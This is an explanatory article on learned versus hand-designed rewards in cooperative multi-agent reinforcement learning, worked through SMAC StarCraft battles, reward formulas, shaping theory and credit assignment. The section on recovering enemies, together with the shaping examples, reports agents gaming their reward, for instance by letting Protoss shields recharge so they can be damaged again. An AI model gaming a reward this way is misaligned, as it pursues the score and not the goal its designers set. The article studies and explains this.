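# Learned reward functions versus hand-designed game rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

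## Rewards and teamwork in StarCraft experiments

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which returns a number, the reward, after each step. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment. In the cooperative case, the agents form a team and all receive the same reward.

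Designers of game benchmarks usually write a rule for the built-in reward, mostly points for damage, kills and victory, and the game computes it at every step. A learned reward replaces this rule with a function, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to data to score states and actions. Much of the research relevant to choosing between the two for teams of agents uses the same set of small StarCraft battles.

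### Five marines against six

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players run an economy, build an army and fight. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark that covers only the fighting. It consists of 14 battles in which a separate learning agent controls each allied unit and the game's scripted AI commands the opposing army. Each agent must act on what its unit can see from its position, whereas a human player, or a program that plays the full game, gives orders to all units centrally.

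In the battle called 5m_vs_6m, five marines, the game's basic infantry with guns, face six. Because the units are identical, the larger army should win a plain exchange of fire, so the five have to fight better than the six to win.

Each agent observes the distance, relative position, health and type of every unit within a radius of nine around its marine. It receives no information about units outside that circle, so it can't distinguish a teammate who is out of view from one who has died. The shooting range is only six, so a marine often has to move closer before it can hit an enemy it sees.

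At each time step, every agent picks one of twelve actions: do nothing (which only dead units may choose), stop, move in one of four directions, or attack one of six enemies. OpenDILab, which publishes reinforcement-learning software, gives the general count as six plus the number of enemies. Agents can attack only enemies within shooting range. Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the automatic response that makes idle StarCraft units return fire, so a marine shoots only when its agent chooses to. With all five marines alive and every enemy in range, the team has 11 to the fifth power, or 161,051, possible combinations of actions per step.

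The scripted army attacks from the start. An episode, or one complete battle, ends when either side has lost all its units or when time runs out. Running out of time counts as a defeat. D4MARL's documentation page *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* lists the settings of each map, including a limit of 70 steps for 5m_vs_6m.

The five marines mainly have to learn focus fire, which Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *SMACv2*, describe as having all units shoot at the enemies one by one, so that the other side loses units early and deals less damage. But if a target is one hit from death and all five marines fire at it, four shots are wasted. Whether a shot is useful therefore depends on what the four teammates do at the same instant, and in this sense the battle requires coordination. Crude focus fire isn't enough to win. When Samvelyan and colleagues scripted a team that always attacked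 the closest enemy together until it died, the script had a win rate of zero on this map.

SMAC's battles start in nearly the same way every time, which is a known weakness of the benchmark. Ellis and colleagues trained agents that could see only the timestep and their own ID number, and on many maps these agents still won often, in effect by replaying a memorized sequence. They failed to learn to play well on only four maps, including 5m_vs_6m, so that battle does seem to require agents to react to what they see. The successor benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes unit types and starting positions so that its battles generally require this.

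### The decision problem

Researchers write such a battle down as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The name is worse than the thing. Following the definitions that Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets out, the parts are these:

- The state $s_t$ is the true and complete situation at time step $t$: where every unit stands, how much health it has, how soon it can fire again. No marine sees all of it.
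- The local observation $o_{i,t}$ is the part that agent $i$ does see.
- The joint action $\mathbf{a}_t = (a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t})$ collects the actions that all $n$ agents choose at that step. Here $n = 5$.
- The policy $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s rule for acting. It turns the agent's history of observations and actions into a choice, or into probabilities over choices. The joint policy $\pi$ is the set of all five.
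- The team reward $R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ is one number per time step, which all agents share.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The return is the discounted sum of the team rewards over an episode. Training looks for the joint policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

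The expectation averages over randomness in the game and in the agents' choices. Samvelyan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 in their experiments, so a point earned on the seventieth and last step of 5m_vs_6m counts about half as much as a point earned on the first.

This formula has no term for victory, so the team pursues it only as far as $R$ rewards winning or things that tend to lead to it. Replacing $R$ with another function may change the best joint policy, even if the marines, the map and the enemy stay exactly the same. Choosing between a built-in and a learned reward means choosing which function to use as $R$.

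Using a single number $R$ to reward the whole team also creates a practical difficulty. If in one step two marines hit a dying enemy, a third wastes its shot, a fourth retreats and the fifth is already dead, all five receive the same reward. Working out which agent's action, at which moment, caused the team's result is called credit assignment, and some reward functions make it much easier than others.

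Amato points out that finding an optimal policy takes polynomial time in the size of the problem when a single decision-maker sees the full state, but essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP. Practical algorithms therefore compute approximate solutions. This matters for rewards because two reward functions can have the same optimal policy but differ a lot in how easily an imperfect learner gets close to it.

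### Training together, acting alone

Agents that must act separately can still learn together, because training usually takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm has access to all information, including the full state and every agent's actions. In centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE), the algorithm uses this information during training, and each agent then plays using only its own observations.

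Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) falls between two alternatives. In one, a central controller chooses all the actions, in training and in play, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team, and the controller needs fast and reliable communication with every unit. In the other, each agent learns entirely by itself, but its teammates' behaviour keeps shifting because they are learning too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats CTDE as the dominant approach to cooperative problems and as a design principle that many algorithms share. Amato adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has defined it formally.

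Two CTDE algorithms and one method of imitation come up repeatedly in the experiments on learned rewards.

QMIX gives each agent a network that estimates the value of each of its actions. A second network mixes the chosen actions' values into one estimate for the team, and training fits this estimate to the team's rewards. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the mixing weights can't be negative, so a higher value for one agent never lowers the estimate for the team. Each agent can then take its own highest-valued action, and together these choices are also the best joint action by the team's estimate.

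Multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO) adjusts the agents' policies directly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested a version in which a central value function predicts the return from the current situation, using global information that the agents lack. Actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely. The algorithm limits the size of each update because large changes tend to ruin a working policy.

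Behaviour cloning needs no reward. It starts from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of states and joint actions that researchers treat as good play, and trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each situation. This is supervised learning, the same method used to train image classifiers.

Behaviour cloning is an important comparison for any reward learned from demonstrations, because both start from the same recordings. If a team trained with the learned reward plays no better than one trained to copy the expert directly, there was no benefit to learning the reward.

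The reward function is used only during training, not when the marines play. A learned reward can therefore take the full state and all five actions as input without breaking the rule that agents act on local information, just as the central networks of QMIX and MAPPO can. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, makes this argument for central value functions, and it also applies to rewards.

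### Goal, training signal and yardstick

The team's goal, its training signal and the measure of its performance are easy to confuse. In SMAC, the goal is to win battles. The team learns from a reward, which by default is shaped, meaning that it also gives points for intermediate steps such as dealing damage. SMAC also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Researchers usually measure performance by the win rate, the share of test episodes that the team wins.

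A team can earn shaped reward without winning. One that always kills five of the six enemy marines before dying collects a fair amount of shaped reward but has a win rate of zero. Training on one signal and evaluating on another is normal and acceptable. Yu and colleagues also do this in a football game, where they train on a dense reward and report how often the team succeeds in the scenario.

Samvelyan and colleagues encourage everyone to train on the default reward so that algorithms compete on equal terms. Training on a learned reward departs from that advice, but the two rewards can still be compared if the teams trained on them are tested in the same battles, with the same map files and enemy difficulty setting. The win rate then means the same thing for both teams.

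Test win rate is a somewhat coarse measure. The standard procedure pauses training every 10,000 time steps and runs 32 test episodes with random exploration switched off. Each battle changes the score by about three percentage points, and a team that truly wins half its battles will often score nine points too high or too low by chance. For this reason, Samvelyan and colleagues report the median of five independent training runs. WhiRL's *SMAC*, the official code release, also comes with a warning that performance is not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II, so comparisons within one paper are generally safer than comparisons between papers.

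Return can also measure a team's performance, but it depends on the reward function $R$ used to compute it. A score of 15 under the built-in reward is therefore not comparable to a score of 15 under a learned one. To compare two teams by return, researchers have to score both with the same reward function, and the built-in reward is the natural choice.

Comparing teams by how much built-in reward they collect favours the team that trained on it. By definition, no team can collect more built-in reward in expectation than the best possible policy for that reward. So if a team that trained on a learned reward scores higher, the built-in reward can't have been the wrong training target by that measure. It is more likely that the first team's training fell short of the best policy, and that the learned reward, or something that came with it such as expert data, brought the second team closer.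 If the teams are compared by win rate instead, the built-in reward may be hard to learn from, or it may reward the wrong behaviour.

### The question, and where a learned reward comes from

Experiments can compare a reward that researchers fit to data with the designers' rule in the same game by testing which trains a team better, faster or more transferably. "Better" means a higher win rate, or a higher built-in return, at the end of training. "Faster" means fewer steps of play to reach a given level, although the count should arguably include the play used to learn the reward. "More transferably" refers to performance in battles from which no real data entered the training, which researchers call zero-shot tests. Transfer can mean that the policy, the reward function or a learned simulator carries over to the new battle, and these are quite different achievements.

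A comparison between learned and hand-designed rewards can be unfair even when both are tested on the same game. A reward learned from expert recordings contains information about good play that a team trained from scratch never had, and a new method often changes the learning algorithm along with the reward.

Learned rewards come from roughly three sources. The first is demonstrations, from which inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would make the recorded behaviour optimal or likely. *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea in Learning before Interaction, the method behind the most direct comparison with SMAC's own reward. The second source is judgments by a person or a program about which of two trajectories is better. Researchers then fit a reward that gives the preferred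 trajectory the higher score. The third is the agents' own play. For example, Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward gives each agent an extra reward of its own and tunes it so that the team collects more of the shared reward.

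## How the game's built-in reward is computed

Agents in SMAC train on a reward that the benchmark's code computes from the health of the units on the map, rather than on StarCraft II's own running score. The reward for a win depends heavily on the size of the enemy army, and on some maps a team that never wins can come close to the maximum.

### Two rewards for the full game

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released the StarCraft II Learning Environment, an interface through which learning programs play StarCraft II. SMAC also runs on it. In the full one-against-one game, a player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings, and a match lasts between a few minutes and an hour.

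The environment offers two rewards for the full game. One is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, with zeros at every step before the end. Vinyals and colleagues call this the reward they really care about. But a game runs for thousands of steps, and an early choice of building may have decided it long before the agent receives the final reward.

The alternative is the Blizzard score, named after the game's publisher. Human players see it only at the end of a game, but the environment reports it at every step, so a learning algorithm can use the change in the score as a reward. The score is the sum of the player's current resources, completed upgrades, and all units and buildings that are alive or under construction. Mining raises it, and losing a unit or building lowers it. Training a soldier leaves it unchanged because the player swaps resources for a unit of the same value.

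This score does not depend on anything the opponent owns. A player who mines undisturbed and never attacks keeps earning points, which fits Vinyals and colleagues' observation that the score correlates with winning only "to some extent". Their baseline agents made no significant progress on the full game.

SMAC's default reward is nearly the opposite of the Blizzard score, since it includes the enemy's losses but not the team's own.

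### SMAC's default formula

Samvelyan and colleagues describe a shaped reward that can include damage dealt and received, deaths on both sides, and a bonus or penalty for the result. In the default version, which they used in all their experiments, the team receives points only for the damage it deals, each enemy it kills (10 points) and winning the battle (200 points). The code then rescales the total so that the maximum per episode is about 20.

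Damage includes shields, a second layer of protection that some units have on top of their health. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, spell out this rule and the rescaling. They rebuilt SMAC as a lighter program that doesn't need StarCraft II and matched its rewards to the original. One more detail comes from *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on exploration in multi-agent learning whose appendix describes SMAC's reward code. The code takes an absolute value before it adds the win bonus. Put together, the reward at time step $t$ is

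$$r_t = \frac{20}{M}\left(\left|\sum_{e} \Delta_{e,t} + 10\,k_t\right| + 200\,w_t\right)$$

$$M = \sum_{e}(h_e + s_e) + 10\,n + 200$$

Here $\Delta_{e,t}$ is the health and shield that enemy $e$ has lost since the previous step (negative if the enemy has recovered), $k_t$ is the number of enemies killed in this step, and $w_t$ is 1 if the team has just won and 0 otherwise. In the second line, $h_e$ and $s_e$ are the full health and shield of enemy $e$, and $n$ is the number of enemies. $M$ is therefore the most a team can earn before rescaling if no enemy recovers.

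Papers often print a simpler version of this reward. For example, *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the damage, the 10 points for each kill and the 200 for winning, but leaves out shields, the absolute value and the rescaling. In battles between marines, which have no shields and don't recover health, the simpler version differs from the actual reward only in scale.

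If enemy units recover no health or shield, the damage terms of an episode add up to the total health and shield they have lost. The undiscounted return then depends only on how much damage the enemy army has taken, how many of its units are dead, and whether the team won. Every win scores 20, whether one marine survives or all five. Shooting at an enemy that a teammate's shot has already killed does not change the reward.

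By default, the reward ignores the team's own losses. According to *UneVEn*, one setting adds a penalty for them, and another controls the penalty's weight, which starts at 0.5. At that weight, the team loses half a point for each point of health or shield its units lose, and 5 points for each of its units that dies. At a weight of 1, losses in both armies would count equally.

### What happens when enemies recover

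Marines stay wounded, but many other units heal. The shields of the Protoss, one of the game's three factions, recharge after a period without damage. Units of another faction, the Zerg, slowly regain health all the time.

SMAC's default reward takes the absolute value of a sum that is negative when the enemies recover more in a step than they lose. The code turns that negative sum into a positive reward, so the team can earn points for the recovery and again for the new damage. If recovery counted as negative damage instead, an enemy that lost 50 points of shield, regained them and lost them again would earn the team 50, then −50, then 50, the same total as if it had lost them only once.

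On the map 3s_vs_5z, the enemy has five Zealots, Protoss melee fighters with 100 health and 50 shield each. $M$ is 750 + 50 + 200 = 1,000, so 50 points of damage add 1 point of return and the win bonus adds 4. After stripping a Zealot's shield, the team can back off until the shield has fully recovered and then strip it again. The recovery and second strip add 2 points if no other enemy takes damage during the recovery, so two such rounds add as much return as the win bonus.

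Agents found a version of this trick, as Mikayel Samvelyan, first author of the SMAC paper, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about unexpected behaviour in AI systems. Trained policies could have killed Protoss units but repeatedly let the units' shields recover and damaged them again. This maximized the reward but was poor play.

Dharna and colleagues report that a patch later closed the exploit. Regeneration still seems to have had some effect on the score, though, since Michalski and colleagues warned in 2023 that returns can exceed 20 when enemies regenerate.

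*UneVEn* includes a small test of how much this matters for learning. It compared the default with two settings that drop the absolute value, one with no weight on the team's own losses and one with a weight of 0.5. The learners were QMIX and value-decomposition networks (VDN), a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' values. On most maps the choice made little difference, but on some, dropping the absolute value improved performance. The zero-weight setting is more informative because it differs from the default only in how it treats recovery. *UneVEn* suggests that agents may be learning from a positive reward for letting enemies heal. This hypothesis fits Samvelyan's account well.

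### What a win is worth

In 5m_vs_6m, the enemy marines do not recover health, so $M$ is a simple sum. Each marine has 45 health, so the six enemies contribute 6 × 45 = 270 points for damage and 6 × 10 = 60 points for kills. The win adds 200, which brings $M$ to 530. After rescaling, the win bonus is worth about 7.5 of the 20 points, and taking one enemy marine from full health to death is worth about 2.1.

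A team that kills five of the six marines and then loses earns 5 × 55 = 275 points, or 10.4 after rescaling, which is more than half the maximum return. If it also reduces the last marine to one point of health, it scores 12.0, about the most a losing team can get on this map.

On 2c_vs_64zg, two Colossi (Protoss walking machines) face 64 zerglings (small, fast Zerg units with 35 health each). The damage is worth 64 × 35 = 2,240 points, the kills are worth 640, and the win is still worth 200, for a total of 3,080. Winning therefore counts for about as much as killing four or five zerglings. A team that kills 63 of them and loses to the last one scores 18.4 out of 20, before counting any health the zerglings regain.

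The same calculation works for other maps. This table ignores regeneration:

| Map | Enemy army | Points before rescaling | Share of points for winning | Return for killing all but one enemy and losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 marines | 365 | 55% | 6.0 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 6 marines | 530 | 38% | 10.4 |
| corridor | 24 zerglings | 1,280 | 16% | 16.2 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 30 marines | 1,850 | 11% | 17.2 |
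| 2c_vs_64zg | 64 zerglings | 3,080 | 6% | 18.4 |

The reward emphasizes winning much more on some maps than on others because the bonus for winning is always 200, while the points available for damage and kills grow with the enemy army. Adjusting the bonus for each map would fix this, but Samvelyan and colleagues strongly discourage such tuning.

If we ignore discounting and regeneration, a policy that wins every battle scores 20, the maximum, so the default reward has the right optimum whenever such a policy exists. The reward is less reliable for ranking imperfect teams.

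### Why return can hide the win rate

Suppose one team on 5m_vs_6m loses every battle but always kills five enemy marines. Its average return is 10.4. A second team wins 40% of its battles and kills only two enemies in each of the rest. A defeat with two kills scores 4.2, so this team's average return is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 4.2, or 10.5. The two averages are nearly equal, even though the teams' win rates are 0% and 40%.

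On 2c_vs_64zg, a team that never wins can average a higher reward than one that usually wins. A team that wins 80% of its battles and kills half the zerglings in the others averages 17.9, while a team that always kills 63 of the 64 zerglings but never wins averages 18.4.

This matters when papers report return instead of the win rate. *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does so for its experiments in SMAClite, and explains that a return of 20 corresponds to a win rate of 100%. That is correct at the very top of the scale if enemies don't regenerate. Below the top, a given return is compatible with a range of win rates. If $L$ is the highest return that a losing team can get and $G$ is the average return, the win rate $p$ must satisfy

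$$\frac{G - L}{20 - L} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{G}{20}$$

The win rate is at its upper limit if the team deals no damage in the battles it loses, and at its lower limit if it almost wins them. If the lower limit is negative, it is set to zero. On 5m_vs_6m, where $L$ is about 12, an average return of 15 could mean a win rate anywhere from 37% to 75%. On 2c_vs_64zg, where $L$ is about 18.6, the same return could mean a win rate anywhere from 0% to 75%.

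In practice the range is probably narrower, because few teams lose every battle with only one enemy zergling left alive. A large gap in return on a map with few enemies is decent evidence of a gap in win rate, but a one-point gap on a map with dozens of enemies is not.

### Variants in use

Many papers change the built-in reward, often to test whether a method can cope with less frequent feedback. The labels "sparse" and "dense" are unreliable because their meanings vary between papers.

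The strictest version rewards only winning, like SMAC's own sparse option. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives +1 when all enemies are dead and nothing otherwise. The paper also uses a version it calls dense, which isn't SMAC's default. In that version, an agent gets +1 when it damages an enemy and −1 when its own health falls, and defeating the whole enemy army earns 200. A hit therefore earns 1/200 of the reward for a win, regardless of how much damage it does.

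A middle version drops the points for damage and keeps those for kills and victory. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces a method called LIGHT, takes this setting from an earlier method, MASER, and calls it sparse. "Semi-sparse" is a better name, because the team still gets feedback each time it kills an enemy unit or loses one of its own.

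Other papers change when the reward is given. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the 5m_vs_6m scenario in SMAClite, sums the dense reward over the whole battle and gives it only at the end. The learner receives the same total but has to work out which moments earned it. The paper also gives each surviving agent 200 divided by the number of agents for a win, so the total win bonus depends on how many agents survive, unlike in SMAC's default.

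SMAX, the re-implementation of SMAC in JAX, changes the default reward in a more useful way. It measures damage as a share of the enemy army's full health and gives half of the maximum return for damage and half for winning, so a win has the same weight on every map. A team that killed 63 of 64 zerglings and then lost would get just under half the maximum return in SMAX, compared with 92% in SMAC.

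The variants differ in how they score a defeat in which a team on 5m_vs_6m kills five enemy marines, leaves the sixth unhurt and loses all five of its own.

| Reward | What earns points | Score for this defeat, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC default (dense) | Damage, 10 per kill, 200 for a win | 52% |
| SMAC with own losses at weight 0.5 | The same, minus half the value of the team's own losses | 26% |
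| Default total, delayed | The same total as the default, in the final step | 52% |
| Semi-sparse | 10 per kill, 200 for a win | 19%, before any deduction for own losses |
| Win-only, +1 or 0 | Winning | 0% |
| Win-only, +1 or −1 | Winning, with a penalty for losing | The minimum, −1 |
| SMAX default | Damage and winning, half each | 42% |

Returns under different variants are not comparable, since the same battle can score 52% under one variant and nothing under another. Win rates mean the same thing under every variant if the battles are the same, but they also depend on how hard the training signal made the task. If a new method wins 60% of its battles after training with a win-only reward and an older one wins 80% after training with the default, nobody can tell from these figures which algorithm is better.

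*UneVEn* shows how much one number in the reward can affect the outcome. When the team's own losses had a weight of 0.5, QMIX and VDN won almost all their battles on the maps tested. With a weight of 1, which counts own and enemy losses equally, both algorithms failed on many maps, as did several newer ones. Early in training, when the agents coordinate badly, this weight makes attacking appear to lose more reward than it gains. On 5m_vs_6m, a team that exchanges five marines for five would receive zero, the same as a team that never meets the enemy.

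The dense reward is a harder test for a learned reward than the win-only reward is. Beating the win-only reward shows that frequent feedback helps, which SMAC's designers already assumed when they made the dense version the default. Showing that learning a reward is better than writing one requires agents trained with the learned reward to win more often than agents trained with the dense reward on the same maps.

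## Why a damage-based reward can slow the learning of coordination

SMAC's default reward gives a team points from its first successful shot, which is far more feedback than a single reward at the end of the battle. These points can still slow the learning of coordination because they change the objective the team maximizes, favour actions with immediate effects, and can make a joint manoeuvre look worse than uncoordinated shooting. Like every other team reward, including a learned one, they also don't show which agent earned them.

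### Damage points change the objective

Designers add points for damage to guide the team towards victory, but the learning algorithm maximizes the total reward. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls early experiments with shaped rewards in which agents were rewarded in one area and not penalized for leaving it, so they gained by returning repeatedly. Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that went round in circles, collecting its shaping reward. The SMAC agents similarly let Protoss shields recharge so that they could strip them again.

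Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of shaping that avoids this. It assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent can be given an extra reward for moving to a more promising state and an equal penalty for moving back, so that, apart from discounting, a round trip earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while other kinds of added reward may change it.

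The reason is that nearly everything cancels when the extra rewards are summed over an episode. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. For an episode that stops after $N$ steps, Grześ shows that the return with shaping, $U_\Phi$, differs from the original return $U$ by only two terms:

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

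The agent's actions determine where the episode ends, so they affect the potential of the last state, $\Phi(s_N)$, but not that of the first, $\Phi(s_0)$. The last state's potential therefore has to be zero, or the guarantee fails. Grześ gives an example with two final states. Reaching the good one earns a reward of 100 and reaching the bad one earns nothing, but their potentials are 10 and 1,000. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the shaped reward is about 110 for the good state and 990 for the bad one, so the agent learns to prefer the bad one.

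SMAC's damage points come close to this form. Let $H(s)$ be the enemy army's remaining health and shields plus 10 for each enemy still alive, and set $\Phi(s) = -H(s)$. Without discounting, $F$ is $H(s) - H(s')$, which equals the damage dealt in that step plus 10 for each kill. This equality fails when enemies regain health or shields, because SMAC's code takes an absolute value. With discounting, $F$ has a small additional term, $(1-\gamma)H(s')$, which SMAC leaves out, so the default reward slightly favours early damage over late damage.

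The bigger mismatch comes at the end of the battle, when the potential should be zero. It is zero after a win, because no enemy is left, but negative after a defeat, because some enemies are still alive. The losing team therefore keeps partial credit for damage and kills. On 5m_vs_6m, ignoring discounting, these points add up to 330 for a win, 275 for a defeat with five kills, and 0 for a defeat without a single hit.

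The default damage-based reward can favour a plan that never wins over one that sometimes does. Suppose one plan always kills five marines and then loses, while a riskier plan wins half the time and otherwise achieves nothing. Before rescaling, the first plan earns 275 points, while the second averages 265, half of the 530 points earned for a win.

The repair, following Grześ, is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out. A team that loses to one unhurt marine would then receive the missing 55 points in the last step. This brings the damage total to 330 in every battle, so only the win bonus still differs. The risky plan now averages 430 points and the safe one 330.

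How often the partial credit matters depends on how random the outcome is. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, restate a result from single-agent learning that two reward functions have the same optimal policies in an environment without randomness if they rank all trajectories in the same order. If enemies don't regenerate and there is no discounting, the default reward ranks every win above every defeat, just as a win-only reward does. The two differ only in how they rank defeats. They therefore conflict only when a team has to weigh a chance of winning against a defeat that earns a lot of partial credit, which imperfect teams have to do very often.

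### The guarantee with several agents

With several agents that each have their own reward, there may be no single best policy to preserve, so theorists look at Nash equilibria, sets of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the guarantee to this case, and Grześ notes that their proof uses the same potential for all agents. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) allows each agent its own potential. It also proves a converse, that for any shaping reward that lacks this form there may be a game in which the equilibria change, though this doesn't show that SMAC's battles are such games.

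The guarantee is stronger for a team that shares one reward. The shaping adds the same constant to the return of every joint policy, so the best joint policy stays the best.

However, the guarantee does not ensure that the agents will learn what they should, because a team game can have a poor equilibrium as well as a good one, and potential-based shaping preserves both. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that such shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with different initial value estimates. A potential based on enemy health would therefore give the learner an initial estimate that states with lower enemy health are better, which it could later correct from experience. SMAC's uncorrected damage points, by contrast, permanently change the objective.

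### One number for the whole team

Credit assignment can be difficult even within a single step. Suppose each hit takes 6 points of health, enemy A has 6 points left, and enemy B is unhurt. Marines 1 and 2 shoot at A, marine 3 shoots at B, and marine 4 retreats. The team earns a reward of 16 for damaging and killing A and 6 for damaging B, so each marine receives 22, including the one whose shot was wasted.

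The classical remedy is the difference reward. It compares the team's reward with the reward the team would have received if agent $i$ had taken some default action $c_i$, such as stopping, while everyone else did the same as before:

$$D_i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i))$$

$\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents except $i$. The table shows the difference rewards for this step and for the same step if marine 2 shoots at B instead.

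| | Marines 1 and 2 both shoot at A | Marine 2 shoots at B instead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 22 | 28 |
| Marine 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Marine 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Marine 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Marine 4 (retreats) | 0 | 0 |

When both marines shoot at A, each gets a difference reward $D_i$ of zero because the other would have killed A anyway. Marine 2 would gain 6 points by switching targets. The second term of $D_i$ doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, so any change of action that raises the agent's difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. The agents therefore still pursue the team's goal, but their teammates' actions add less noise to their individual rewards.

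Difference rewards require calculating rewards for actions that no agent took. This means replaying each step in the simulator once per agent or learning a model that predicts those rewards. COMA, which Samvelyan and colleagues tested on SMAC, uses a central value function to make a similar comparison between the action an agent took and its alternatives. It won only 1% of battles on 5m_vs_6m, against 70% for QMIX. This is weak evidence against difference rewards, though, because Samvelyan and colleagues attribute COMA's poor results to its less efficient use of data.

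The results suggest that how an algorithm handles the shared reward matters a great deal. On the map 3s5z, where both armies have three Stalkers (Protoss ranged units) and five Zealots, independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats the team's reward as its own and learns alone, won 10% of battles. VDN and QMIX, which combine the agents' values, won 84% and 97%. Because all three trained on the same default reward, much of the difficulty came from the algorithm rather than from the points given for damage.

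Potentials and individual credit can also work together. *MARS-RA* (2026) estimates how much agents contribute to a joint task and turns these scores into a potential, which gives the learner information about who helped without changing the objective. Because the scores change during training, the potential depends on time as well as the state.

### Actions whose value shows late

The retreating marine in the table gets a difference reward of zero, although its retreat may have been the best move of the step. Damage points favor shooting over retreating because a shot earns points immediately, while a retreat earns nothing until the marine returns to the fight.

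A badly wounded marine can fire once more and die, or fall back while the enemies turn to another target. Firing earns 6 points before rescaling. Falling back earns 60 if it lets the marine fire ten more shots, but those points come one shot at a time, many steps afterwards, mixed in with the points of four teammates. By default, the marine's death also carries no penalty beyond the loss of the damage it could still have dealt.

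A learner has to discover the value of retreating by comparing the outcomes of many battles. Suppose that a timely retreat raises the average return by 0.5 on SMAC's scale of 20, and that returns vary between battles with a standard deviation of 4. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the learner would need around 500 battles with the retreat and 500 without it. In practice, value functions reduce this number by pooling experience from similar situations, but the learner receives the reward for shooting immediately and needs no such averaging to detect it.

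Delayed reward is the main difficulty on one SMAC map, 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers face five Zealots that beat them at close range. Samvelyan and colleagues describe kiting as the only winning strategy, in which the Stalkers keep running, make the Zealots chase them, and shoot when it is safe. They call this a delayed reward problem because it takes at least 100 time steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, a win bonus that arrives after 100 steps is worth only 37% of its full value at the start of the battle. Even with this delay, QMIX and VDN learned to win most battles (87% and 91%), while independent Q-learning won 45% and COMA won none.

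Designers could shorten the delay between a retreat and its reward by switching on SMAC's penalty for the team's own losses, because a retreat that avoids damage would then save points within a few steps. A learned reward could give credit at the moment of the retreat, which Learning before Interaction attempts to do.

### Good joint moves that look bad during exploration

Early in training, agents act more or less at random, so each one judges its actions by how well they work with teammates that are doing the same. An action that works very well with the right response from teammates but very badly otherwise will therefore look bad, and the agent may drop it before its teammates have learned that response. Researchers call this relative overgeneralization.

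In a small game invented to illustrate this, two marines face a stronger enemy, and each can fall back to a narrow passage, shoot, or stop. If both fall back, they win at the passage. If only one falls back, the other dies without achieving anything. If both shoot from where they stand, they do a lot of damage but lose. The table gives the pair's points, with marine A's choices in the rows and marine B's in the columns.

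| | B falls back | B shoots | B stops | Average for A if B acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A falls back | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| A shoots | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| A stops | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |

The best joint action earns 8, but shooting looks better to A as long as B acts at random. B has the same payoffs, so both learn to shoot more often, which makes falling back look even worse. If B no longer stops and chooses only between shooting and falling back, A does better by falling back only when B falls back more than 43% of the time.

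In this game, the damage points cause the problem. A win-only reward would give 1 for the top left cell and 0 for all others, so falling back would look best from the start. But this works only because the game has a single step. In a real battle, a team that acts at random will almost never complete a manoeuvre, so a win-only reward would give it almost nothing to learn from.

Damage points can also prevent relative overgeneralization. In the *UneVEn* runs that counted the team's own losses in full, attacking did not seem worthwhile. Under SMAC's default reward, attacking never seems worse than doing nothing, which makes focus fire easier to discover but retreats and ambushes harder.

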